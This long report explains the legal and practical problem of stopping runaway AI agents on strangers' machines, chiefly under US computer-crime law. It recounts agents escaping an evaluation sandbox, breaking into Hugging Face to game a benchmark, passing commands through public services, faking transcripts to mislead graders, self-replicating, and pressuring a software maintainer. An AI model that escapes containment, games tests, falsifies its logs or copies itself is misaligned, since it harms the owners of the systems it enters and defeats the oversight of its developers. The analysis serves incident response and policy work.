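# Legal authority to stop a runaway AI agent running on other people's infrastructure

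## How an AI agent comes to run on other people's systems, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model together with a program that lets it act on computers, accounts and networks over many steps. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. Most agents work on machines that their developer (the organisation that built or runs the agent) or its customers own or rent, so whoever runs the agent can switch it off. They may no longer be able to if the agent breaks into somebody else's computer or cloud account and keeps running there. It is then a runaway agent, one that acts outside what its developer or operator authorised and that nobody has yet stopped. A computer or account that it uses without permission is a hijacked machine.

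The legal right to stop an agent (authority) and the practical ability to do so (capacity) normally belong to the same party, but not once the agent is running on a hijacked machine. The machine's owner, meaning the person or organisation entitled to decide who may use it, can unplug or wipe it without asking anyone, but may not know that an agent is there. The agent's developer may know exactly what to shut down but have no right to log in and do it, since computer intrusion law generally depends on the owner's permission. The agent also relies on intermediaries such as cloud hosts, internet providers and domain registrars, which can often cut a machine off but seldom see what is running inside it.

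In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026) treats this mismatch as central to the legal problem of stopping agents and tries to measure it. Two language models coded about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about four-fifths of the 1,213 that Perez kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, somebody usually had the means to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores but lacked clear authority, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. The incidents cover very different systems, so this is weak evidence about hijacked machines, but it gives reason to doubt that a new legal power would be enough without somebody able to use it.

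### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The framework divides that software into a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and access to services. For the purpose of stopping an agent, the two can be treated as a single program, as Perez does.

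The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the bigger models need a server with specialised processors. The program is ordinary software that will run on almost anything. The two usually run on servers belonging to different firms and exchange messages over the network. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown therefore has no effect until a program acts on it, and conventional measures, such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop a program. With a runaway agent, however, many of those passwords, accounts and connections belong to strangers.

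### Three arrangements

Who can take such measures depends on where the two parts run. There are three main arrangements, and a real incident could mix them.

A program that runs on hijacked machines but calls a model on the developer's servers is the easiest to stop. It needs that model for every new decision, so the developer can cut it off by suspending the account or taking the model offline, without entering anyone else's computer. (The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 depended on their developer even more heavily. OpenAI reported that they ran in its own test environment and controlled scripts on the hijacked machines from there.) Cutting off the model doesn't remove the program, its files, its scheduled tasks or its stolen passwords, and it doesn't cancel commands already sent. If the program also holds a key to another company's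 model, it can continue with that one. The developer's records of incoming calls are worth keeping because they may be the best available list of the hijacked machines.

An agent is much harder to stop once the model itself runs on the hijacked machines, whether a person copied it there or the agent did. The model no longer depends on calls to the developer, so the developer can't stop it by closing accounts. Each copy has to be stopped separately, by the machine's owner, the company that hosts or connects the machine, or someone acting under a court or government order. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a finished copy in its experiments depends on nothing outside its own machine, so defenders have to disable every copy. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, never had a way to shut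 off other people's copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) warns that the spread of powerful models could make controlling them impossible.

A model that customers reach only through the developer's servers cannot transfer its own weights, but an agent built on it can install a different model. When Air and colleagues tested such agents, they supplied the weights of an openly published model, and the agents installed it on the target. If the developer then cut off the original agent, a working agent built on another company's model would remain.

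An agent can also rent computing power, using stolen credentials or stolen money to open accounts at cloud hosts and run its program there, and perhaps a model too. The host controls the machines, has a contract with the supposed customer and can suspend the account from its own console, so one company has most of the authority and capacity needed to stop the agent there. But the host has difficulty recognizing the agent, which looks like a paying customer. Suspending an account at one host also doesn't affect the agent's accounts at other hosts. And if the agent took over a genuine customer's account, suspending it stops that customer's legitimate work. In RepliBench, a set of tests the UK's AI Security Institute ran in 2025, AI models did consistently well at obtaining computing power from providers, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

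### Six sites of interruption

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent, and finds that each allows only a partial stop. Perez assumes an agent in ordinary use, set up by a deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) on machines the deployer has a right to use.

| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
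| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, substitute another tool or reroute | Deployer |
| The program's server | Shuts the program down | Someone or something can start the program again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with actions already under way | Model provider |
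| The computing hardware | Withholds access to processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, and do not reach their operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be damaged | Utility or data centre |

The right-hand column changes when the agent runs on hijacked machines. The program's server now belongs to a stranger. If the machine also holds a copy of the model, that stranger controls the model and its server too, and the model provider no longer has a role. Control over tools passes to the services for which the agent holds stolen passwords, and each service can revoke its own password. An agent on several hundred machines has several hundred program servers, possibly with nearly as many owners.

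The physical sites are of limited use. Export controls do not affect a processor already installed in an office, and cutting power to a data centre also takes down its other customers. Switching off the power works well for an owner who wants to stop one machine, but it risks losing records that investigators need to find the next one. In a note, Perez adds a site missing from the list, the channel through which a group of agents exchange messages. Shutting it would not stop any of the agents, but it would stop them sharing passwords and results.

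Stopping the agent at any of these sites does not undo the messages it has sent, the orders and payments it has made, or the records it has changed. In Perez's summary, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." On a hijacked machine, the changes might include extra user accounts that let the agent back in, and the agent may have copied private data elsewhere. Legal permission to stop the agent may not cover cleaning up after it, or the reverse.

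Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes containment, which cuts off the infrastructure an AI system needs, from threat neutralization, which removes the threat before containment is lifted. If containment is lifted without neutralization, any dormant copies the system left can start again. Gruetzemacher writes about national or global catastrophes, but the same thing can happen on one office server if its owner cleans it and then restores it from a backup that contains the agent.

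### Botnets, and what an agent changes

Most of the legal experience with stopping software on other people's machines comes from botnets. A botnet is a set of hijacked machines that one operator controls remotely, usually to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic until it fails. Each machine runs a small program called a bot, and most of the machines' owners never notice. In the classic design, the bots contact a computer called a command server for instructions.

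Defenders usually attack the link between the bots and the command server. With the help of a court, a registrar or a host, they take over the internet address that the bots contact and point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. The bots keep connecting but receive no more orders from the operator. The unwanted software stays on the machines, typically dormant, and the incoming connections show the defenders which machines carry it. Before AI agents appeared, botnet operators had already responded with spare servers, domain names that change from day to day, and peer-to-peer designs in which the hijacked machines pass commands to one another, leaving no central server to attack.

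An AI agent differs from a bot in two ways. First, an agent with access to a model can keep working towards its task without an operator, while a bot without instructions mostly sits idle. Second, a bot's ways of reaching its operator are in its code, where analysts can find them and sometimes block them in advance, but an agent that loses one route can look for another that nobody wrote down. A sinkhole depends on defenders knowing where the bots will connect next, so it may not work against an agent.

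An agent that relies on a hosted model depends on its calls to the developer as much as a classic botnet depends on its command server. Because the developer wants the agent stopped, such an agent may well be easier to shut down than an ordinary botnet, at least once the developer has recognised it. An agent that carries its own model is harder to stop, although it has a weakness that bots lack. A bot is tiny and can run on almost any machine, whereas a capable model can take up tens of gigabytes and needs a powerful processor. This limits where the agent can run and gives the machine's owner or host a better chance of noticing the traffic and the load.

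### Evidence on models that copy themselves

That hard case deserves more weight if models can copy themselves in practice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the program's code and the software needed to run them.

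In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that openly published models could copy themselves to another machine on a test network, breaking into it without help. The best of these models, small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, produced a working copy in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. Agents built on Anthropic's hosted models had to install a supplied model instead of their own. Their success rate rose from 6% with a May 2025 release to 81% with a February 2026 release. In another run, copies spread in sequence from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

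The targets were easy, however, with one deliberate weakness each and no defences, and the experimenters had told the agents to make the copies. O'Reilly, a security expert outside the study quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malware has copied itself for decades, but knew of nobody who had done this in the wild with a locally run language model.

Whether a model can do this is a separate question from whether it would try without instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified tests of replication across computers, and success on them rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute had no evidence then of models attempting replication spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than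 half of the models tested attempted it when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. These findings may not conflict, because a model that copies itself to keep an assigned service running is not obviously acting spontaneously. The owner of the machine it copies itself to has the same problem whether or not the model acted spontaneously.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, describes the evidence on autonomous replication as conflicting. It weighs two studies, one mildly for and one mildly against, and finds that neither shows an agent sustaining itself against realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection. Both studies date from 2025, so the review's assessment of capability is already somewhat dated. The point about obstacles also applies to the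 newer experiments, because a run of a few hours against undefended machines is weak evidence of whether an agent could last for weeks while owners and hosts were looking for it.

The need for powerful processors may also be temporary. The Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) considers replication on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models small enough to run on these devices can already complete many of the individual steps, but make mistakes when combining them. Larger models manage the whole sequence in simplified tests. At the past rate of improvement, the small models would match them by the end of 2026, and replication on real devices would be possible soon after. Zhou and Freeman expect the spread to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but hard to shut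 down because there is no central point to switch off. Householders would be the people with clear authority over the devices, but few would think to check them.

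## The intrusions of 2026 and who stopped them

The best documented case of AI agents breaking into other people's computers is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and searched Hugging Face for anything that would help them cheat the test. For days, neither company knew what the agents were doing. Neither needed a court's permission to stop them, because each eventually acted on machines it owned.

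### Missed chances at OpenAI

OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, and it had signs of trouble well before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. In May, OpenAI reported, agents in training began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. By 26 May some had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Others, in an unrelated workload, had found access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, and used them to run a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

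On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. This time OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had made a new message board out of folder names. OpenAI had in effect closed the channel between the agents for about three days. Perez adds that channel to the list of places to interrupt agents.

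OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It may be right, but the June episode suggests that better alerts would not have been enough, because people investigated that alert and let the run continue.

### The break-in and the cut-off

On 9 July the agents took over a container (a sealed-off compartment for running software) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and it became their outside base. Hugging Face dates the first command run with full control of the container to 04:01 UTC, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, while OpenAI's timeline has 11:34. Early on Saturday 11 July the agents uploaded a dataset file designed to make a Hugging Face server return its secret credentials when it opened the file. That afternoon they ran their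 first command on one of Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator control over several clusters of servers.

Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nothing connected them or raised their priority in time. The attack happened on a weekend, which probably contributed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other repairs, a change to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

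The company cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered dates from 14:14 UTC. It rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It had the legal authority to shut the intruder out because it owned the servers. It did not know whose agents they were, and did not need to know in order to shut them out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) independently supports the date. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research wrote it using the agents' own transcripts, which show the agents losing access then. But the transcripts also show that a large share of the runs had ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified.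 METR does not know why. Hugging Face closed the intrusion, but by then the attack was much smaller than on the Saturday, and nobody has identified anything Hugging Face did to shrink it.

Investigating the attack was harder in one respect than stopping it, because the commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried for analysing the attack logs blocked its requests. Their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an exploit from an attacker preparing one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. METR's investigators encountered the same kind of safeguard while working at OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without it.

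The figures usually given for the attack, four and a half days and 17,600 actions, are accurate for the whole campaign, which included the escape from OpenAI's test environment and the takeover of the Modal container as well as the break-in at Hugging Face. The first recovered action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, which later corrected its own wording on this point. The daily counts add up to 17,613, and almost 5,000 of those actions came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions that Hugging Face recovered.

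### A week to find the source

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without being able to name the model behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July, working from a talk that OpenAI gave in August.)

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems, where agents were again breaking into the research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory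 server, so each company held part of the evidence the other needed. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The source was therefore identified nine days after the first entry and seven days after the cut-off. Perez gives the delay as four days, which is right only if the count starts from the public disclosure on 16 July. Hugging Face had already kept the agents out for six days when OpenAI began stopping the runs. OpenAI had the simplest means of ending the attack, a switch on its own machines, but nobody used it in time to help Hugging Face.

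OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to find everything it wanted to turn off, even on its own machines, with full authority and its security staff already mobilised. It reported that it had shut down the workloads using that family of internal research models by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down one more version of a model from the family, which had been getting little traffic.

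### The other owners

Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only owner involved. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. One served as a relay and another as storage. These match the Modal container and an account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1.

| Whose machine or account | What the agents did with it | Who ended the use | When the owner learned of it |
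|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on production servers, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, as owner, on 13 July | Detected the intrusion itself; learned the source on 20 July |
| A Modal customer | Ran commands in its container and attacked from there, from 9 July | Neither Modal nor OpenAI has said | Neither has said |
| A user of Organization 1 | Stored credentials and attack files, 9–13 July | OpenAI started a process to preserve and remove the public files after the alert of 19 July | OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July |
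| Holders of two further accounts | Read their contents | OpenAI has not said | OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July |

The Modal customer is the closest example of an owner who has authority over a hijacked machine but doesn't know that an agent is using it. Hugging Face described whoever set up the container as an unknown third party. Modal said the breach did not reach its platform or other customers, and that the customer had built the application to run code submitted by anyone on the internet. The agents' commands may well have looked to Modal like the application's normal activity. Modal could presumably have suspended the customer's container, and the customer could have deleted it, but one of them first had to notice something wrong.

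Hugging Face also retrieved some of the agents' logs from that container during a "counter-intervention" against the intrusion, according to the summary of its technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Much of what the public knows about the attack, including the count of 17,600 actions, comes from those logs. However, the container belonged to somebody else, and the summary does not indicate whether Modal or its customer had agreed. Perhaps they had, or perhaps an application open to everyone needed no further permission. If neither is true, Hugging Face entered a third party's computer without its owner's authority in order to deal with an attack. The episode has attracted little attention, but that may only mean that the owner did not want to complain.

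### Where the agents were running

The agents did more than attack third-party systems. They also worked from them, although the model and its program never left OpenAI's test environment.

The agents installed a short script on Hugging Face's servers. The script checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Agents at OpenAI read the results and wrote the next commands. The agents also passed instructions through paste sites and a service for capturing web requests. According to noze, they used more than a hundred single-use addresses on that service. Because the agents set up no command server of their own, a defender could not have cut the connection by seizing one, as botnet defenders do. The commands passed only through ordinary services with plenty of legitimate users.

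If OpenAI had stopped its runs on 11 July, the scripts would have kept checking for commands, without receiving any, until Hugging Face removed them. The model ran on the developer's servers, which is the easiest arrangement to stop. The incident still fits the scenario of a runaway agent on strangers' machines in that the systems had several owners, some of them unaware, and the developer controlled the model but had no right to enter those systems. It only resembles the hard version of that scenario, in which the model itself runs on the hijacked machines.

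Schneier on Security compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that also began as an experiment, and asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime statute. The answer depends partly on intent. The comparison is misleading about how to stop an agent. Switching off OpenAI's runs would have prevented the agents from issuing any more commands, whereas the Morris worm copied itself from one machine to the next, so switching off its author's computer would not have stopped it.

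Other agents also left their test environments in 2026. OpenAI has found a few outside accounts that its models accessed during other evaluations, and Anthropic has disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. This case is less like the scenario than the attack on Hugging Face is. The agent reportedly acted through a code submission and new accounts, and a maintainer can reject the code and a platform can close the accounts. The institute also had the authority and ability to stop the agent because it was running the test.

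### What METR could establish

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran the internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards off. One long-running agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

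Because the agents were so centrally coordinated, removing a few of them might disproportionately disrupt the rest. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the coordinators' runs ended, but many other runs ended at the same time, so the coordinators' effect on the decline can't be isolated. METR also attributes some of the decline to the agents finding nothing useful about how the test was scored. It believes their main purpose was to learn about the scoring, whereas both companies had described an attempt to steal the answers.

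The agents also interfered with the records that investigators rely on. Many were working on tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got the answer. Some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear traces of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it had. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors read different logs from the ones METR received. The faked commands that METR spotted were small and obvious tests, and setting up the trick left visible traces. Still, a developer that uses its agents' transcripts to reconstruct a list of hijacked machines should check the list against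 network records that the agents could not reach.

METR's access was unusually good for an outside group. Its three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, received free use of its models but no payment, and went back twice for more data after pointing out gaps. But there were too many transcripts for people to read, most of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, do much of the reading. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates and could redact non-public information, though METR reports no undisclosed redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

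The agreed scope matters more than any of this for the question of who could have stopped the agents, because it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The evidence for what OpenAI knew in June and how quickly it reacted on 19 July therefore comes from the company itself. Its contacts with Hugging Face are better supported, since both companies took part in them.

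### Perez's count of 1,400 incidents

Even a well-documented incident cannot show how often anyone manages to stop a harmful AI system. Perez's study provides broader evidence. It found no stop in roughly 80% of the incidents it retained, and mostly a lack of technical capacity where agents were involved. The strength of this evidence depends on how the incidents were coded. Two language models from different laboratories coded them independently, under a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance.

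Using two coders from different laboratories guards against the quirks of a single model. It gives less protection against errors that both share, which are a real possibility for models trained on much the same text, so even high agreement would indicate consistency more than accuracy. The judgement about what was missing is the least reliable part of the exercise, because it depends on whether someone could have done something that did not happen, namely stop the system, and people rarely write incident reports with that question in mind.

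The 80% also depends on which incidents were collected. A collection of incidents of AI harm will tend to leave out systems that somebody switched off before they did damage, so the share without a stop is likely to be higher than among misbehaving AI systems in general. The collection will also leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed, which matter most for agents on hijacked machines and which no method based on public records can count.

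The attack on Hugging Face does not fit neatly into Perez's division between missing authority and missing capacity. Perez counts Hugging Face's response as a stop that relied on "a private firm's own defenses" and on no special law for AI. But OpenAI also failed to end its own runs between 9 and 19 July, even though it had the legal right and the technical means, because it did not realise that it needed to. Perez's wider theory allows for this kind of failure, since it treats the evidence that should trigger a stop as a separate requirement, but the headline result about agents does not show how often that requirement was the one not met. If this was common, some cases that look like a lack of technical capacity may be failures to notice the problem, which better shutdown controls would not have fixed.

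## What computer intrusion law forbids a rescuer to do

OpenAI and Hugging Face did not need permission to stop the July attack, because each acted on its own machines. In most countries, a developer that logs in to someone else's machine without permission to stop its agent commits a computer intrusion, even if it has the password the agent used. In the US, the developer can lawfully stop serving the model. It may also be able to leave a stop message for the agent to collect, though the law on that is unsettled. It cannot lawfully log in to the machine to end the agent's process or delete its files without the owner's permission, and having a good reason is unlikely to be a defence.

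### The US offences and the government exemption

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It applies to any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. In practice that means almost any computer connected to the internet.

The basic offence, in subsection (a)(2), is to access a computer intentionally and without authorization and thereby obtain information, even if no harm results. A list of running programs is information, so a rescuer who logs in and looks for the agent has probably committed the offence before changing anything. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the person acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. Prosecutors could argue that a developer that logs in partly to limit its own liability is acting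 for commercial advantage.

Subsection (a)(5) contains three further offences, which all involve damage.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental state as to the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intent to cause damage without authorization | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
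| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization | None, but the access must cause loss as well as damage | 1 year |

Only (a)(5)(A) can apply to someone who never accesses the machine. The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. A rescuer who deletes an agent from ten machines could therefore face the ten-year maximum even if no owner loses money.

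Damage means any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. Read literally, this covers shutting down an agent, because that makes a program unavailable. The definition has no exception for programs the machine's owner does not want. A defendant could reply that the machine works better without the agent. That reading is sensible, but it is not safe to rely on when planning an operation.

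Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue for compensation and an injunction. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating, so an owner who finds an unexplained login and hires a security firm could soon have $5,000 in losses, even if the rescuer did no harm. The ten-computer threshold does not support a civil claim, so the owners must show one of the other harms. The statute also bars claims for negligent software design, so an owner cannot use it to sue a developer merely for building an unsafe agent.

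Subsection (f) exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by federal, state and local law enforcement agencies and by US intelligence agencies. The exemption gives those agencies no new powers, because the activity must already be lawful on some other basis, such as a warrant. It does not mention private companies. A developer could argue that its activity is the FBI's if it is carrying out an FBI operation at the FBI's direction, but not if it acts first and informs the FBI afterwards. The exemption also does not clearly cover the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian body that helps US organisations protect their networks, because its job is neither law enforcement nor intelligence.

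### Four ways for a developer to stop its agent

| Act by the developer | Does the developer enter the hijacked machine? | Effect there | Position under the CFAA without the owner's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to serve the model | No | The program gets no more decisions from the model | Lawful |
| Leaving a stop message that the agent collects | Arguably not | The program ends | Unsettled |
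| Logging in to end the process | Yes | The program ends | Offence |
| Deleting the agent's files | Yes | Programs and data disappear | Offence, with the heaviest penalties |

A developer decides who may use its own servers, so it can refuse the agent's requests without anyone else's authorization. The program on the hijacked machine may then fail, perhaps halfway through changing a file, but the developer has only withheld a service that the machine's owner had no right to. The remaining risk is mainly contractual, if the agent was using a genuine customer's account.

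A stop message works only if the agent fetches instructions. The script that the July agents left on Hugging Face's servers would have collected one within seconds. The developer does not log in, so the offences that require access are hard to apply. But (a)(5)(A) may apply, because the developer knowingly sends a command meant to make a program unavailable. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, requires proof that the defendant "intentionally impaired without authorization". The developer can argue that it may authorise the impairment of its own program and that the machine owner's data is untouched. But the developer does not own the machine, and the definition of damage covers any program, whoever wrote it.

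*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia found that the claimant had adequately alleged CFAA intent against a carmaker. The carmaker had accessed a vehicle's system through a remote software update and caused unintended damage. The court ruled only on the claimant's allegations, and the carmaker had sent out the update, whereas an agent would fetch a stop message itself. Developers should still be cautious, because the developer of a runaway agent has no relationship with the machine's owner and so has a weaker claim to permission than a carmaker.

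A message telling the agent to "stop" is easier to defend than one telling it to "delete everything you have installed and then stop", because with the second message the developer is using the agent to alter files on a stranger's machine. The developer could not easily blame the agent for the result, since Judge Smith (2026) held in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that an AI agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

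Logging in is a much clearer case. The developer intends to enter, knows that the machine belongs to somebody else and sees information once inside. Using the agent's own password or back door makes no difference, because an agent that broke in has no permission to pass on. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that defenders may generally act within their own network but run legal risks beyond it. *On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes John Carlin, a former Justice Department lawyer, who similarly thinks the law likely prohibits accessing even the attacker's own systems without government authorization. The owner of a hijacked machine is usually another victim, so the rescuer's legal position is, if anything, worse.

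There may be an exception for machines open to everybody. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorization as a gate that is either up or down. The Modal customer's container, from which Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs, ran code for anyone on the internet, so arguably it had no gate. That argument would not cover a machine the agent had entered by stealing a password or breaking its defences.

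Deleting files is the clearest case of intentional damage. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the agent may have hidden its program inside software the owner needs, and the files may be the owner's only evidence of what happened. Raghavan and colleagues warn that an operation against one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) on a cloud service can affect neighbouring machines. The people using those machines could sue, whatever the rescuer intended.

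### Good motives, implied consent and necessity

None of these offences depends on why the person accessed the system. Defense Daily reported in 2015 that Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the government heavily discouraged hacking back. Motive matters more when prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. Under the Justice Department's charging policy for the CFAA, *9-48.000*, they should decline to prosecute good-faith security research, which includes correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. A developer that fixed the flaw its agent used to get in might qualify, but one that only removed the agent would have to argue that an unwanted program is itself a security flaw.

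Federal prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone simply for hacking back, so a careful developer that stopped a dangerous agent would probably not go to prison. But few companies would want their staff to depend on the federal charging policy, which creates no enforceable right and doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop computer owners from suing.

Implied consent is a more attractive argument, because most owners would presumably be glad to lose the agent. But authorization under the CFAA normally means permission that somebody has given, and an owner who doesn't know about the agent has given none. English law is slightly more favorable to the rescuer. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who flooded a former employer with emails, the High Court held that anyone who runs an email system implicitly consents to ordinary messages but not to an attack. To illustrate the difference,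 the court asked what the employer would have said if the sender had telephoned first. An owner asked in the same way might well agree to a stop message but refuse to have files deleted before a lawyer, an insurer or the police had seen them, so consent to one act does not imply consent to the next. A developer who can telephone the owner should ask instead of guessing.

The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. Federal courts that have considered it generally require a choice between two evils, an imminent harm, a reasonable expectation that the crime will prevent that harm, and no legal alternative. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise the defence when a statute does not provide for it. The CFAA does not provide for it. Because Congress included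 an exemption for government agencies, a court might conclude that Congress chose to leave private rescuers out.

Most rescuers would fail the necessity defense's requirement that there be no legal alternative, because they could call the owner, the cloud host or the police, or go to court. The defense is strongest when an agent spreads faster than any of these can respond, like the copies that Air and colleagues saw reach three further machines in under three hours. Even then, the rescuer would need to show an imminent and serious harm, such as danger to a hospital's equipment, for each machine it entered. If the defense succeeded, the rescuer might still have to pay for any damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a Minnesota court made a shipowner compensate a dock owner for damage done by keeping the ship tied up in a storm, even though that was prudent.

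### Reading the agent's traffic

A rescuer will often want to read what an agent is sending before stopping it, to find the other machines it is running on. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications in transit, except by a party to them. A model's developer is a party to the agent's calls to that model, so the developer can read and keep them, although they may contain private data taken from the machine's owner.

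To justify intercepting messages between two hijacked machines, the developer might argue that the agent is its tool and that the developer is therefore a party to everything the agent sends. But that argument would also make the agent's break-ins look like the developer's own. The Wiretap Act does allow the interception of an intruder's communications on a computer if the owner agrees, but only by someone acting under government authority as part of an investigation. Raghavan and colleagues warn that monitoring software that tracks an attacker beyond the defender's own network could violate both the Act and the CFAA.

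A separate statute, section 2701 of title 18, protects stored messages. According to *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, a person commits this offence by intentionally accessing a facility that provides a communication service, without authorization or in excess of it, and thereby obtaining or altering a stored communication or preventing authorized access to it. A developer that logged in to an email account the agent had hijacked could commit the offence without accessing the hijacked machine. Reading messages that are open to anyone, like some of those the July agents exchanged, carries much less risk.

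### Whose access an agent's access is

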